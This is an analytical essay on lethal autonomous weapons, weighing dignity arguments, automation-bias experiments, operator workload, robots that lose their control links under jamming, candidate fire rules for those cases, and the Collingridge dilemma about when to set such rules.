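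Heyns's reference to law enforcement matters because the argument from dignity is easier to make about a police robot than about one on a battlefield. A police officer may generally shoot somebody only because of what that person is doing, so the officer has to consider the individual. In war, a soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy fighter simply because he is an enemy fighter. The law of war requires soldiers to consider the individual when he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight, but it does not otherwise require them to have a reason specific to him.

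Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to express respect for the enemy, or even express disrespect. The main objection is that older weapons show no more respect. A 2016 reply, also titled *Robots and Respect*, called the difference "illusory".

Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines for the same reason, so they are a weak counterexample to his argument. He argues that when a mine explodes, nobody has taken responsibility for deciding who dies. Artillery is a harder case for him. Suppose a gun crew shells a wood at night because a radio intercept suggests that a platoon is sleeping there. The gunners see nobody and know nothing about the men they kill. If dignity requires somebody to look at each victim, most artillery fire violates it too, yet few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban artillery.

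One reply is that a person who looks at the target can show mercy. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, because the man looked like a fellow creature. The law allows more killing than many soldiers are willing to do. *Enabling Soldiers with Robots* (Kneram, 2012), a paper by an Army colonel at the US Army War College, argues that robots lack compassion and remorse as well as fear and anger, and that a natural reluctance to hurt others has always restrained cruelty in war.

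Engineers could program a robot to spare anyone who was half dressed, but they would have to think of that case beforehand, and the next man might deserve mercy for a reason nobody had listed. The gunners shelling the wood have no chance to show mercy. That is a good reason to want an observer there too, but it does not make their shelling forbidden.

Killing by machine may also harm the people who order it. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users along with their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine that nobody has to think about. It also argues that defenders of humane robots compare real soldiers with an idealised machine. The warning about routine is fair, though killing can also become routine when a human operates the weapon.

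Writers who oppose autonomous weapons disagree about how much the case for a ban should rely on dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* puts dignity ahead of the strategic and military arguments. Amanda Sharkey (2018) thinks it is wiser to use several objections, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise dignity. Her position is easier to defend, because dignity gives another reason to someone who already thinks a person should look before a robot fires, but an artillery officer could reasonably ask why the standard applies only to robots.

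### Premise 4: whether the person really judges

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. Several experiments have tested for it in military settings or simulations of them.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds apiece, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. After a robot gave its assessment, they answered again and decided whether to launch a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

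The robot's answers were random, and its introduction had warned participants that it could be wrong. When its answer differed from theirs, they still reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online, where it was worse than chance. A humanlike appearance made only a small difference. Participants reversed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

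These numbers are alarming, but the task made people unusually dependent on the robot. They could not look at the symbol again, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and they were only about 55 per cent confident to begin with. Participants who kept their first answer had been more confident than those who changed it. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military targeting, and they did not test soldiers.

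*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a larger and more varied group, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer.

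They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most, so a little knowledge seems to have increased people's trust and a lot seems to have reduced it.

The advice was sometimes right, however, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants had also scored only 53 per cent in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, and a person who is more or less guessing has good reason to take advice. The study is better evidence of when people defer to AI than of how often they are wrong to do so.

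Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which a careful look could settle the answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent include rounds in which the AI was right. The cadets were more willing to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians.

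The cadets had also been much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice compared with 52 per cent for the other group. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they could not establish that military training caused it. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust because, judging by the number of rounds, it appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

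Advisers can influence moral choices too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months in a simulated command post, 41 with a talking robot as their assistant and 21 with a human. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 changed their choice. The robot persuaded 20 of its 41 cadets and the human 10 of 21, almost the same share. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

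Removing the AI would not make an operator's judgment independent, because people also defer to other people. But a human adviser with a bad habit misleads only one command post, while an army could install the same faulty software in all of them.

Other professions offer some comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. Deference can evidently wear off, at least among people who are confident in their own judgment and have the authority to ignore the tool.

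### One operator approving many targets

No participant in these experiments had to approve hundreds of targets in a shift. American forces now have software that can propose targets at that rate. The Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, AI systems helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

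A small staff does not by itself prove that nobody is checking the targets. If software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 20 people each spend 12 hours dividing up the reviews, they can spend about 14 minutes on each target. One person reviewing all of them in 12 hours without a break would have about 43 seconds for each. Armies rarely publish how they divide this work.

The best-known allegation of hasty approval concerns Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters. According to early reports, people had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders would accept. If they are right, the officer who set that level made a decision affecting everyone on Lavender's list before anyone reviewed the names.

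Software that is usually right can be harder to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator whose software is right 99 times in 100 may approve dozens of targets before meeting a mistake. By then the operator has little reason to expect one and gets no warning when it comes.

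### Whether weak oversight defeats the requirement

This evidence doesn't show that human control is only nominal or that armies should abandon it. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, people were usually right before they heard from the robot, and its bad advice made them less accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence against unreliable advice than against human judgment.

An operator would be useless if, under good conditions, he or she rejected correct and mistaken targets at the same rate. These experiments do not test that with trained soldiers, reliable software and real video. Until somebody does, poor results under poor conditions are a reason to improve the conditions. The cadets' results suggest that people are harder to mislead when they can do the task themselves and check the evidence. So besides the original picture and the freedom to refuse, an operator needs enough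 practice at identifying targets without help to notice when the software is wrong.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. A similar approach reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the Holbrook study committed to an answer before the robot disagreed, and most still changed their answers, so deciding first may help but is clearly not enough.

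An army could also test its operators during ordinary work, as airports do by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that baggage screeners examine. With the weapon disconnected, a targeting system could occasionally show the operator a recorded scene with a wrong label and log whether the operator caught the error. If operators approve most of the mislabeled scenes, the commander knows that the human check has failed and can slow the work down or add people.

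Some units will not have the people or the time to review each decision properly, so under the requirement their robots will fire less often. If the army instead keeps the operator but shortens each review to a few seconds, it gets the worst arrangement, because the public believes a person is deciding and the operator takes the blame for mistakes they had no real chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls somebody in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the damage in a crash.

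### Army officers who objected to armed ground robots

Some doubts about remote judgment came from inside the Army and concerned robots that a person already controlled. In 2010 Shay advised American commanders not to use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan. The operator's camera had a narrower view and lower resolution than the human eye. The operator might also be in danger, so he would have to watch the screen and his surroundings at once. She expected more unlawful killings as a result.

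Shay's other objections have little to do with who makes the decision to kill. Counterinsurgency depends on winning people's trust, and she thought that "driving a robot into a home and opening fire" would signal to the occupants that Americans valued their own safety more than Iraqi or Afghan lives. She also held that soldiers, who have the right to inflict harm, must accept some risk of suffering it, and that shifting that risk to civilians to save soldiers was unethical.

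Supporters of armed ground robots replied that the United States was already using Predator drones to fire missiles at people. Shay did not think the comparison worked. Some complaints about the drones, such as the use of CIA civilians as operators and the strikes outside the two war zones, did not apply to ground robots. She also conceded that a robot's machine gun should do less damage to bystanders than a Hellfire missile.

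For Shay, the important difference between drones and ground robots was military necessity. A drone can reach a target in remote mountains where there are no American troops, and it can circle until he moves away from other people. A ground robot of that time had to stay within a few hundred metres of its operator, and often much closer in a town. If soldiers were already that close, they could deal with the target themselves, probably more quietly, so she saw no compelling military reason to use the robot.

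Her answer was persuasive for a patrol in Afghanistan in 2010, but it is weaker for the Ukrainian crossroads, where the operator was about 10 kilometres away and the robot replaced infantry who would have been exposed to Russian drones. Her concern about what the operator can see remains, but better cameras and observation from the air have reduced it. Her point about trust still applies wherever soldiers live among civilians whose support they need.

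Kneram worried more about politicians, who may find it easier to start a war if robots spare their country's soldiers. He also feared that remote operators would judge less well because they were physically separated from their enemies. He wanted robots that find bombs and scout ahead for soldiers, but opposed lethal robots that replace soldiers. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not address his concern about starting wars, because remotely operated robots spare soldiers just as well as autonomous ones.

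### How far each premise reaches

Heyns (2017) wrote that people remain in the "wider decision-making loop" of autonomous weapons, while a computer determines whom to attack and when. A commander who posts a robot at a bridge overnight is in that wider loop because he chooses the place, the hours and the type of target, but he does not choose the particular truck that the robot destroys.

Responsibility requires no more than this, as long as the commander understood the robot well enough to be fairly held accountable for what it did. Proportionality usually requires no more either, because the commander weighs the value of closing the bridge against the likely harm before switching on the robot. Both principles support holding a human responsible for the attack, but neither requires a human to decide on every target.

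Surrender and injury are different because they can happen seconds before the shot, hours after the commander made the plan. A person or a machine therefore has to judge, before each shot, whether the target has surrendered or been injured. This supports requiring a human decision for every engagement, as long as a person working with software catches mistakes that the software would miss alone. If careful tests showed that the person added nothing, this argument would no longer support the requirement.

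The dignity argument supports the strictest rule, however accurate the robot becomes. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* similarly says that duty-based arguments in general can justify particularly restrictive versions of meaningful human control. But anyone who relies on dignity alone still has to explain the case of the gun crew shelling the wood.

Suppose the driver of that truck stops short of the bridge, climbs out and raises his hands, and the robot's software fails to recognise the gesture. The commander can be held responsible for using the robot, and may even have estimated the risk correctly, but nobody is watching who could stop the robot from firing.

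## The argument for letting a robot fire when its operator cannot

An operator cannot watch for raised hands, or approve a shot, over a link that a hill or a jammer has cut. Some officials and scholars conclude that the robot should then be free to fire by itself. They argue from necessity, roughly as follows:

1. In a serious war, control links will fail or lag.
2. A robot that holds its fire whenever that happens is lost or useless.
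3. An enemy may accept no such limit on its own robots.
4. Engineers can make the robot reliable enough to choose its targets.
5. An army should therefore let it fire alone.

In *Ground Robotics*, a set of slides from about 2016, Scharre gave speed and loss of communications as the only two reasons for taking a person out of the loop. He asked whether a vehicle that has lost contact should use force if somebody attacks it, or even before an attack, and left the question open. He also quoted Pentagon officials from that year. Melissa Flagg, a senior research official, said in March that autonomous weapons did not necessarily need to happen, but "we also have to put the options on the table". Frank Kendall, the head of weapons buying, said more bluntly in August that others would build them with fewer constraints, and that the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it didn't.

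### Whether links fail when the robot needs to fire

Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, goes further than any of them. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he calls the requirement that a person approve each lethal engagement "effectively dead". The requirement depends on a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Ukraine's drone commander says movement is close to suicidal within about 25 kilometres of the line on either side. Jamming there routinely cuts the links to drones. Carey also quotes a British armed forces minister who insisted that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required".

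"Effectively dead" is an overstatement. Operators apparently still chose the targets for Ukraine's armed ground robots at the crossroads and near Dobropillya, and Carey accepts that nobody can jam a fibre-optic link. A check that works four days out of five also prevents mistakes on those four days, though Carey writes that a safeguard which survives only in ideal conditions is worse than none. Still, some links do fail, which is enough for the argument from necessity.

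How much a lost link matters depends on when it happens. Suppose a robot's link is down 5 per cent of the time, and enemies attack the post it guards three times a week. If the link fails at random, it will be down during an attack about once every seven weeks. An enemy who jams the link before every attack raises that to three times a week. Accidental breaks are therefore a weak reason to let a robot fire without its operator, and deliberate jamming is a much better one.

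### What holding fire costs

A munition that loses its data link in flight is wasted unless it hits something. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz described Ukrainian weapons that can lose their link in the last kilometre and still fly on to a target, perhaps one from a library of permitted types. He called this ability "an absolute necessity" for armies that face heavy jamming.

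A tracked robot that is being jammed can still be useful without firing a shot. It can stop, keep watching the road, back out of the jamming, or draw fire that reveals where the enemy is. Bob Sadowski, then the Army's chief roboticist, wanted robots for that last job. According to the U.S. Army's *Robots* (2016), he said that no crewed vehicle should have to make first contact with an enemy, and that the robot should be "the bullet catcher".

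The losses can still be serious. In *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (2010), a Naval War College paper, Navy lieutenant commander Jesse Hilliker wrote that anyone who captures a disconnected robot also gets a machine gun, and that insurgents had already rewired a captured American bomb-disposal robot into a mobile bomb. He advised planners to use autonomous lethal robots when reducing their own casualties mattered more than avoiding the propaganda damage of killing bystanders. He therefore considered them suitable for total war but not for counterinsurgency, where he wanted a person to stay in the loop.

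Hilliker's rule has the merit of admitting that the robots will kill some of the wrong people. Its weakness is that it counts dead civilians mainly as bad publicity. A fairer version would count the deaths themselves. Let q be the probability that an approaching man is an attacker, and let S be the number of people he would kill, on average, if he is one and the robot holds its fire. If a shot would stop him, and the robot kills one innocent person whenever it is wrong, firing saves lives only when

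q × S > 1 − q, or q > 1 / (1 + S)

When the robot stands alone, S is zero and nothing short of 100 per cent certainty is enough. If one in five attackers who got past the robot would kill a soldier, S is 0.2 and the required certainty falls to 83 per cent. If every such attacker would kill two soldiers, S is 2 and the required certainty is only 33 per cent.

At 33 per cent, the robot would be shooting a man who is probably harmless. The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, so an army cannot simply program this formula into a gun. But the formula shows that the case for letting the robot fire on its own depends almost entirely on the people behind it.

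### Rivals without limits

In May 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre also quotes General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who described keeping the decision to inflict violence with people as a "fairly bright line".

Deciding faster may not help if the decisions are bad. A robot that empties its gun into decoys or its own side's scouts helps the enemy. A rival's robots might still win by firing first, but guns that automatically shoot down drones and missiles can counter some of that threat without targeting people. Soldiers must also spare civilians and people who surrender, even if the enemy does not.

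The stronger point is a prediction about what governments will do under pressure. Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal highlight it in *Robotics and Military Operations*, a 2018 collection from the US Army War College. Elinor Sloan, one of their contributors, expects limits on autonomous weapons to depend more on changing circumstances than on ethical reasoning settled beforehand. She points out that the United States objected to unrestricted submarine warfare for decades, then dropped the objection within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. This is good evidence that a government may abandon a limit when a war turns desperate, though it is no evidence that the limit was wrong.

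Pentagon policy may already be loosening. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January memo on AI apparently removed a requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment, although the public text of Directive 3000.09 still contains such a requirement.

In mid-2024 Ukraine reportedly sent ten small drones to search for and attack Russians near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, without human control. The drones cut their own communications link before they began searching, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which treats the report as unconfirmed. Necessity does not seem to explain the decision to let them attack on their own. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had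 hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

By these accounts, the drones lost contact by design, and piloted drones could reach the area, at least afterwards. Two soldiers and a truck is also a modest result for ten drones, though nobody can tell which method did better without figures for piloted attacks on similar targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that machines of this kind also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

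### How reliable the software would have to be

In 2016 Selva said that a robot able to decide whether to harm an adversary was already "here", but was "not terribly good". The software has improved enormously since. But in recorded remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast in March, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that today's systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, because nobody had solved their basic unpredictability. He was defending his company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models that way. His claim deserves some belief because he was calling his own product unfit for a customer's purpose, though a narrow program that recognises tanks may be more predictable than a general model like Claude.

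Hilliker's evidence comes from older machines. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun began firing wildly during an exercise, killing nine people, some of whom were trying to shut it down, and wounding 14. Hilliker attributes this to a software fault. He also cites a survey in which 4 per cent of American factories with robots had experienced a major robotic accident. That figure is a share of factories, not a rate per hour of work or per decision, so it is of little use for estimating how often an armed robot would fail.

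An army would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a robot would shoot fewer than one in 1,000 surrendering people. In general, if software makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can have the same confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/n. A simulator could run 3,000 trials in an afternoon, but the result would hold only for people, light, mud and clothing like those in the simulator, and an enemy would look for situations the testers had left out.

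Engineers can make the robot safer by having it fire only when it is nearly certain. Erich Riesen, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, recommends this in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), on much the same grounds as Arkin. Riesen may be right, but such caution also makes the robot fire less often. Someone who thinks a robot that doesn't fire is useless therefore cannot rely on much of that caution to make it safer.

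### Whether a robot can claim self-defence

A soldier who sees a man swing something long towards him may shoot before he is sure it is a rifle, because he could be killed if he waits. If the object turns out to be a shovel, most people, and often the law, will excuse a reasonable mistake. A robot has no life of its own to protect, so, as Hilliker noted, it can hold its fire until it has identified the shooter, even while bullets are hitting it.

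Riesen favours autonomous weapons partly because he thinks a nation has a duty not to expose its soldiers to unnecessary danger. But an army that let its robots fire to protect themselves would give up the patience he also recommends.

Soldiers in war do not need to claim self-defence to attack an enemy fighter, so a robot's inability to claim it does not protect a fighter the robot has positively identified. But the robot cannot use self-defence, as a soldier can, to excuse firing when the target's identity is in doubt.

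Armies also recognise unit self-defence. Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014), citing a handbook on rules of engagement, defines it as a right of commanders to defend their own and certain other units against hostile acts or hostile intent. Some militaries treat it as a duty too. Australian doctrine is narrower. According to the Royal Australian Navy's *Taking the first hit?*, individuals and nations have an inherent right of self-defence, but units do not. Superior officers can therefore restrict unit self-defence by order, and Australian forces need specific authority to defend those of another country.

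On either view, the right belongs to people. A commander might argue that the robot is part of the unit, and that losing it would give the enemy a machine gun. That is a fair reason to prevent its capture, but the robot could lock or disable its gun, which would protect people without killing anyone.

The strongest argument for letting a robot fire without its operator is that soldiers may depend on it. It may be guarding a sleeping squad or dragging a wounded man out of a street. If an attacker is shooting at them, they could die if the robot doesn't fire, and a commander could reasonably claim to be defending them rather than the machine. Still, somebody chose to leave the squad with a single guard whose radio an enemy can jam. An army can often avoid that choice by posting a sentry or running a cable to the robot, though perhaps not when the wounded man is already in the street.

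### Mistakes that nobody can see

An operator who sees a robot shoot a farmer can stop it before it shoots someone else. When the link is down, the robot may keep making the same mistake until contact returns. In the earlier example, the robot's software would shoot three civilians an hour. A supervisor who noticed the first death and switched off the gun would limit the toll to one. If the link were down for an hour and a half, as in the Uran-9's longest outages, the robot would kill four or five.

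Whatever breaks the link to the operator may also affect the robot itself. Hilliker cites operators of three robots who had lost control of them because of electromagnetic interference. Some robots stopped, while others would "drive off the road, come back at you, spin around". Jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation, so a robot may miscalculate its location when that location determines whether it may fire. The robot would thus begin firing on its own when it is most likely to make errors and nobody can correct it.

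Deveraux (2026), in a monograph addressed to the Pentagon, argues that people always control lethal autonomous weapons, because people design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. Investigators can hold people responsible for these decisions. But people make all of them before any mistake happens, just as a soldier who lays a mine does.

### What an enemy gains by jamming

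If a robot always holds fire when it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. This is the best military argument for autonomous fire, and drone designers have already acted on it. According to The Intercept (2024), Russian jamming spurred a shift to drones that lock onto a target and continue after losing contact with the operator.

Letting the robot fire alone would remove that reward, but it would create another for an enemy who wants a scandal. Hilliker describes a fictional scenario by David Bigelow in which insurgents provoke a robot into shooting and have a volunteer jump into its line of fire at the last moment. Investigators eventually expose the trick, but by then the army has sidelined its robots. Insurgents with a jammer could first cut off the operator, who might otherwise see through the trick. Hilliker also suggests that they could attach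 radar transmitters to a school bus to attract a weapon that homes in on radar.

A robot's own side could accidentally switch it from supervised to unsupervised. American troops jam the signals that detonate roadside bombs, and Hilliker lists this jamming, along with mobile phones and Wi-Fi, among the things that can interfere with a robot. A convoy with a bomb jammer might cause the switch by driving past.

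All these problems arise because the rule gives the robot permission to fire when it loses its link. A better rule is that losing the link may reduce what the robot is allowed to do but never add to it. Defenders can also treat jamming as a sign that an attack may be coming, and they can try to locate the jammer because it has to transmit.

### Three figures on a road

Suppose a robot like MAARS is guarding a country road before dawn. Eight soldiers are asleep in a farmhouse 200 metres behind it, and its operator is 900 metres behind it. An enemy jammer 500 metres up the road cuts the operator's link. Three people then come round a bend 300 metres away and walk towards the robot. The man on the left has what looks like a rifle over his shoulder. The man in the middle has both hands at about head height. The third is partly hidden behind them.

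They could be soldiers giving up, fighters with a prisoner, villagers with tools, or attackers faking a surrender. At walking pace they will reach the robot in about three and a half minutes and the farmhouse in six.

The robot can **hold fire**, play a recorded order to stop and keep its camera on the three people. Waiting adds little risk at first. Of the 19 breaks in the Uran-9's link, 17 lasted no more than a minute, and after a minute the three would still be more than 200 metres away. If the link stays down, the robot can drive back to the farmhouse in a little over a minute with its siren on and wake the soldiers. That leaves the road without its guard, and if the three are attackers, they may shoot the robot on the way.

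**Complete an approved engagement.** The robot again holds fire because nobody has approved a target. If the operator had selected the man on the left two seconds before the link failed, the robot could shoot him, even if he had since dropped the rifle.

Flying weapons raise the same problem. America's LUCAS drone can finish its route to a target when jammed, according to The Washington Times (2026). Senator Mark Kelly wanted a clear answer about its AI before the military bought many more, while Lauren Kahn, who worked on the 2023 directive, said it was not an autonomous weapon. Kahn's view is convincing when an operator has sent the drone to a fixed radar station, because the target will still be a radar station when the drone arrives. It is less convincing when the target is a man with a rifle, because he may have been taken prisoner by then.

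Canning, a Navy engineer, started *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* from the observation that people have always aimed their weapons at their enemies. He became known for proposing that machines should target other machines, such as weapons and vehicles, and leave people to target people. The Department of Defense made a similar distinction in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which allowed supervised defensive weapons to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

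The idea works well against an empty drone. It works badly against a truck, which has a driver, and worse against a rifle on a man's shoulder, since a machine gun cannot reliably hit the rifle without hitting the man. Applied strictly, the rule prevents the robot from shooting at any of the three.

Carey proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells, assess the risk in each, and set how much autonomy a certified robot may use there and for how long. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, the robot could attack a defined type of target by itself. Near a hospital, it would need a higher rating or a human operator. The robot would carry the map and a clock so that it could obey these limits without a link to its operator. When the time ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive setting.

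Carey's scheme avoids one problem with jamming, because the permission is the same whether or not the link works. It also leaves a record of who drew each boundary. But suppose the commander has cleared this road for fire at armed people until 6.00, because the villagers have left. The robot shoots the man on the left at 5.42, and the burst may well kill the man beside him. Twenty minutes later it would have spared both, because the permission would have expired. A map can show where civilians are likely to be, but enemy soldiers can surrender anywhere. The commander could add an order to spare any group in which somebody's hands are up, but the robot's software would then have to recognise raised hands at 300 metres in poor light.

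**The robot may fire only in defence of people.** The three are not attacking anybody, so it holds its fire. It may shoot the man on the left if he starts shooting at the farmhouse, but not if he shoots at the robot.

This rule reflects the moral difference between soldiers and equipment, and the man with raised hands survives unless the software mistakes him for the shooter or a stray round hits him. But the attacker gets the first shot, which may kill a sleeping soldier. Commanders will want to let the robot fire when an attack seems about to begin, and firing would then depend again on the software's guesses about intentions.

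| Rule when the link is down | What it saves | What it risks | At 5.40 on the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire | Everyone the software would shoot by mistake | The robot, and soldiers who rely on it | Warns them, then withdraws |
| Complete an approved engagement | A shot the operator has already judged | A target who surrenders after the approval | Holds fire |
| Fire only at weapons and vehicles | Some defence against drones and armour | Drivers, crews and people carrying weapons | Holds fire |
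| Fire within limits of place and time | The robot and its position, even under jamming | Anyone who surrenders or strays into the area | Shoots the man on the left |
| Fire only in defence of people | Soldiers or civilians under attack | Anyone the software mistakes for the attacker | Holds fire unless somebody attacks the farmhouse |

The second rule can meet the human-in-the-loop requirement for a short time, and the third meets it only when nobody is inside the target. The last two rules break the requirement, because software picks the person to kill. Of those two, firing only in defence of people is much easier to justify.

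The soldiers in the farmhouse may not need any of these exceptions, because they are much closer to the robot than the operator is. By the two-ray formula, on flat ground with identical transmitters and antennas at the same height, the jammer's noise at the robot is about ten times as strong as the operator's signal. A signal from the farmhouse would be about 39 times as strong as the noise. If the army gave one of those soldiers a handset and kept him awake, he could look at the robot's picture, order the three to stop, and judge whether the man in the middle was surrendering.

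## The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of the rule

An army has to choose its rule for lost links before it deploys a robot, because nobody can send the robot a new rule once the link is down. How far in advance to choose the rule is harder to settle. When the Pentagon issued its policy in 2012, and when officers said a year later that a person must decide every killing, the United States had no armed ground robot in regular service, so rule writers had to guess how the robots would fail. They now have evidence from Ukraine, but they also have to persuade governments, soldiers and manufacturers who have begun to rely on the machines.

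David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it fairly easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". Other writers call this the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about what makes control hard and how to keep it possible.

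### Entrenchment and competition

A technology becomes entrenched when people have arranged other things around it. A city that has built its suburbs for drivers cannot get rid of cars by passing one law, because people would have no way to reach their jobs. By then the harm may be obvious, but it is harder to act on.

Competition between companies, states or blocs also makes a technology harder to control. According to Genus and Stirling's account of Collingridge's view, competition narrows the range of options and makes influential people less critical, since everyone is trying to improve the same technology instead of looking for another. This applies directly to an arms race between states. Two armies that each want the faster robot will work on reaction times, and their engineers will have little reason to ask whether the robot needs to shoot people.

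Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", using energy planners as his example. They build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows. Armies could get into a similar circle. One side develops robots that fire without human approval in case its rival does, the rival notices and does the same, and both conclude that their forecasts were right.

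He recommended choosing options that are easy to correct, because nobody can predict a technology's effects well enough to get the choice right the first time. With a good option, people discover a mistake quickly, and the expense of correcting it, which he called the *control cost*, is low. He preferred small units, short lead times and low fixed costs, and wanted people to keep alternatives available and keep checking their decision after making it. For example, a power company that plans ten small plants instead of one enormous plant can cancel the last six if demand falls.

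Collingridge distinguished this ease of correction, or corrigibility, from controllability, which is how well the wider society can redirect a technology in time and without excessive burden. A technology that is high in one is usually high in the other, but this is not true of armed robots.

### What the Pentagon could not know in 2012

Directive 3000.09 includes a rule for when control links fail. But when the Pentagon issued it, it did not know how often links would fail in a real war, or for how long. The Uran-9 lost its link 19 times in Syria five years later. The Pentagon also could not have known that a private satellite network would keep robots under control despite jamming, or that the network's owner would cut off one of the armies using it. SpaceX did not begin launching Starlink in bulk until 2019.

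They knew even less about AI. In the autumn of 2012, a few weeks before the directive came out, a neural network called AlexNet won the best-known contest in image recognition with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. That result started the rapid progress that led to software able to recognise raised hands. A policy written around the software of 2012 would have become outdated.

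This is a good reason for flexible wording about equipment. If the directive had specified a type of radio or a method of recognising targets, officials would have had to rewrite it every few years. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has remained in the directive through all these changes.

It is a weaker reason for leaving open whether a person must decide each killing, because that question depends only partly on facts about jamming and software. Someone who thinks a machine should never choose whom to kill doesn't need to know how often radios fail. Someone who would accept a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do could have said in 2012 what evidence would be enough. The directive neither forbids machines from choosing whom to kill nor sets out the evidence needed to allow it.

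Collingridge's remedy also favours a stricter starting point than the Pentagon chose. The comparison below assumes that each rule turns out to be wrong.

| Rule adopted in 2012 | Harm if it is wrong | How people find out | What correction takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person decides every killing | The army loses robots, and perhaps soldiers, because robots hold fire | Exercises with jammers, then losses in combat | A new policy and tested software |
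| Officials decide case by case how much human judgment is enough | Robots kill people whom an operator would have spared | Investigations after the deaths, if the robot recorded enough | New software, more operators and radios, and new training |

Both corrections have drawbacks. Software that chooses targets reliably takes years to develop, so an army that had done no research could not switch to it in the middle of a war. But a rule about the use of force need not forbid research. The Pentagon could have required a person to make every lethal decision in the field while its engineers tested autonomous firing at plywood targets. That would have kept autonomous targeting available as an option, as Collingridge advised, and it would have sacrificed almost nothing at a time when there were no robots to restrict.

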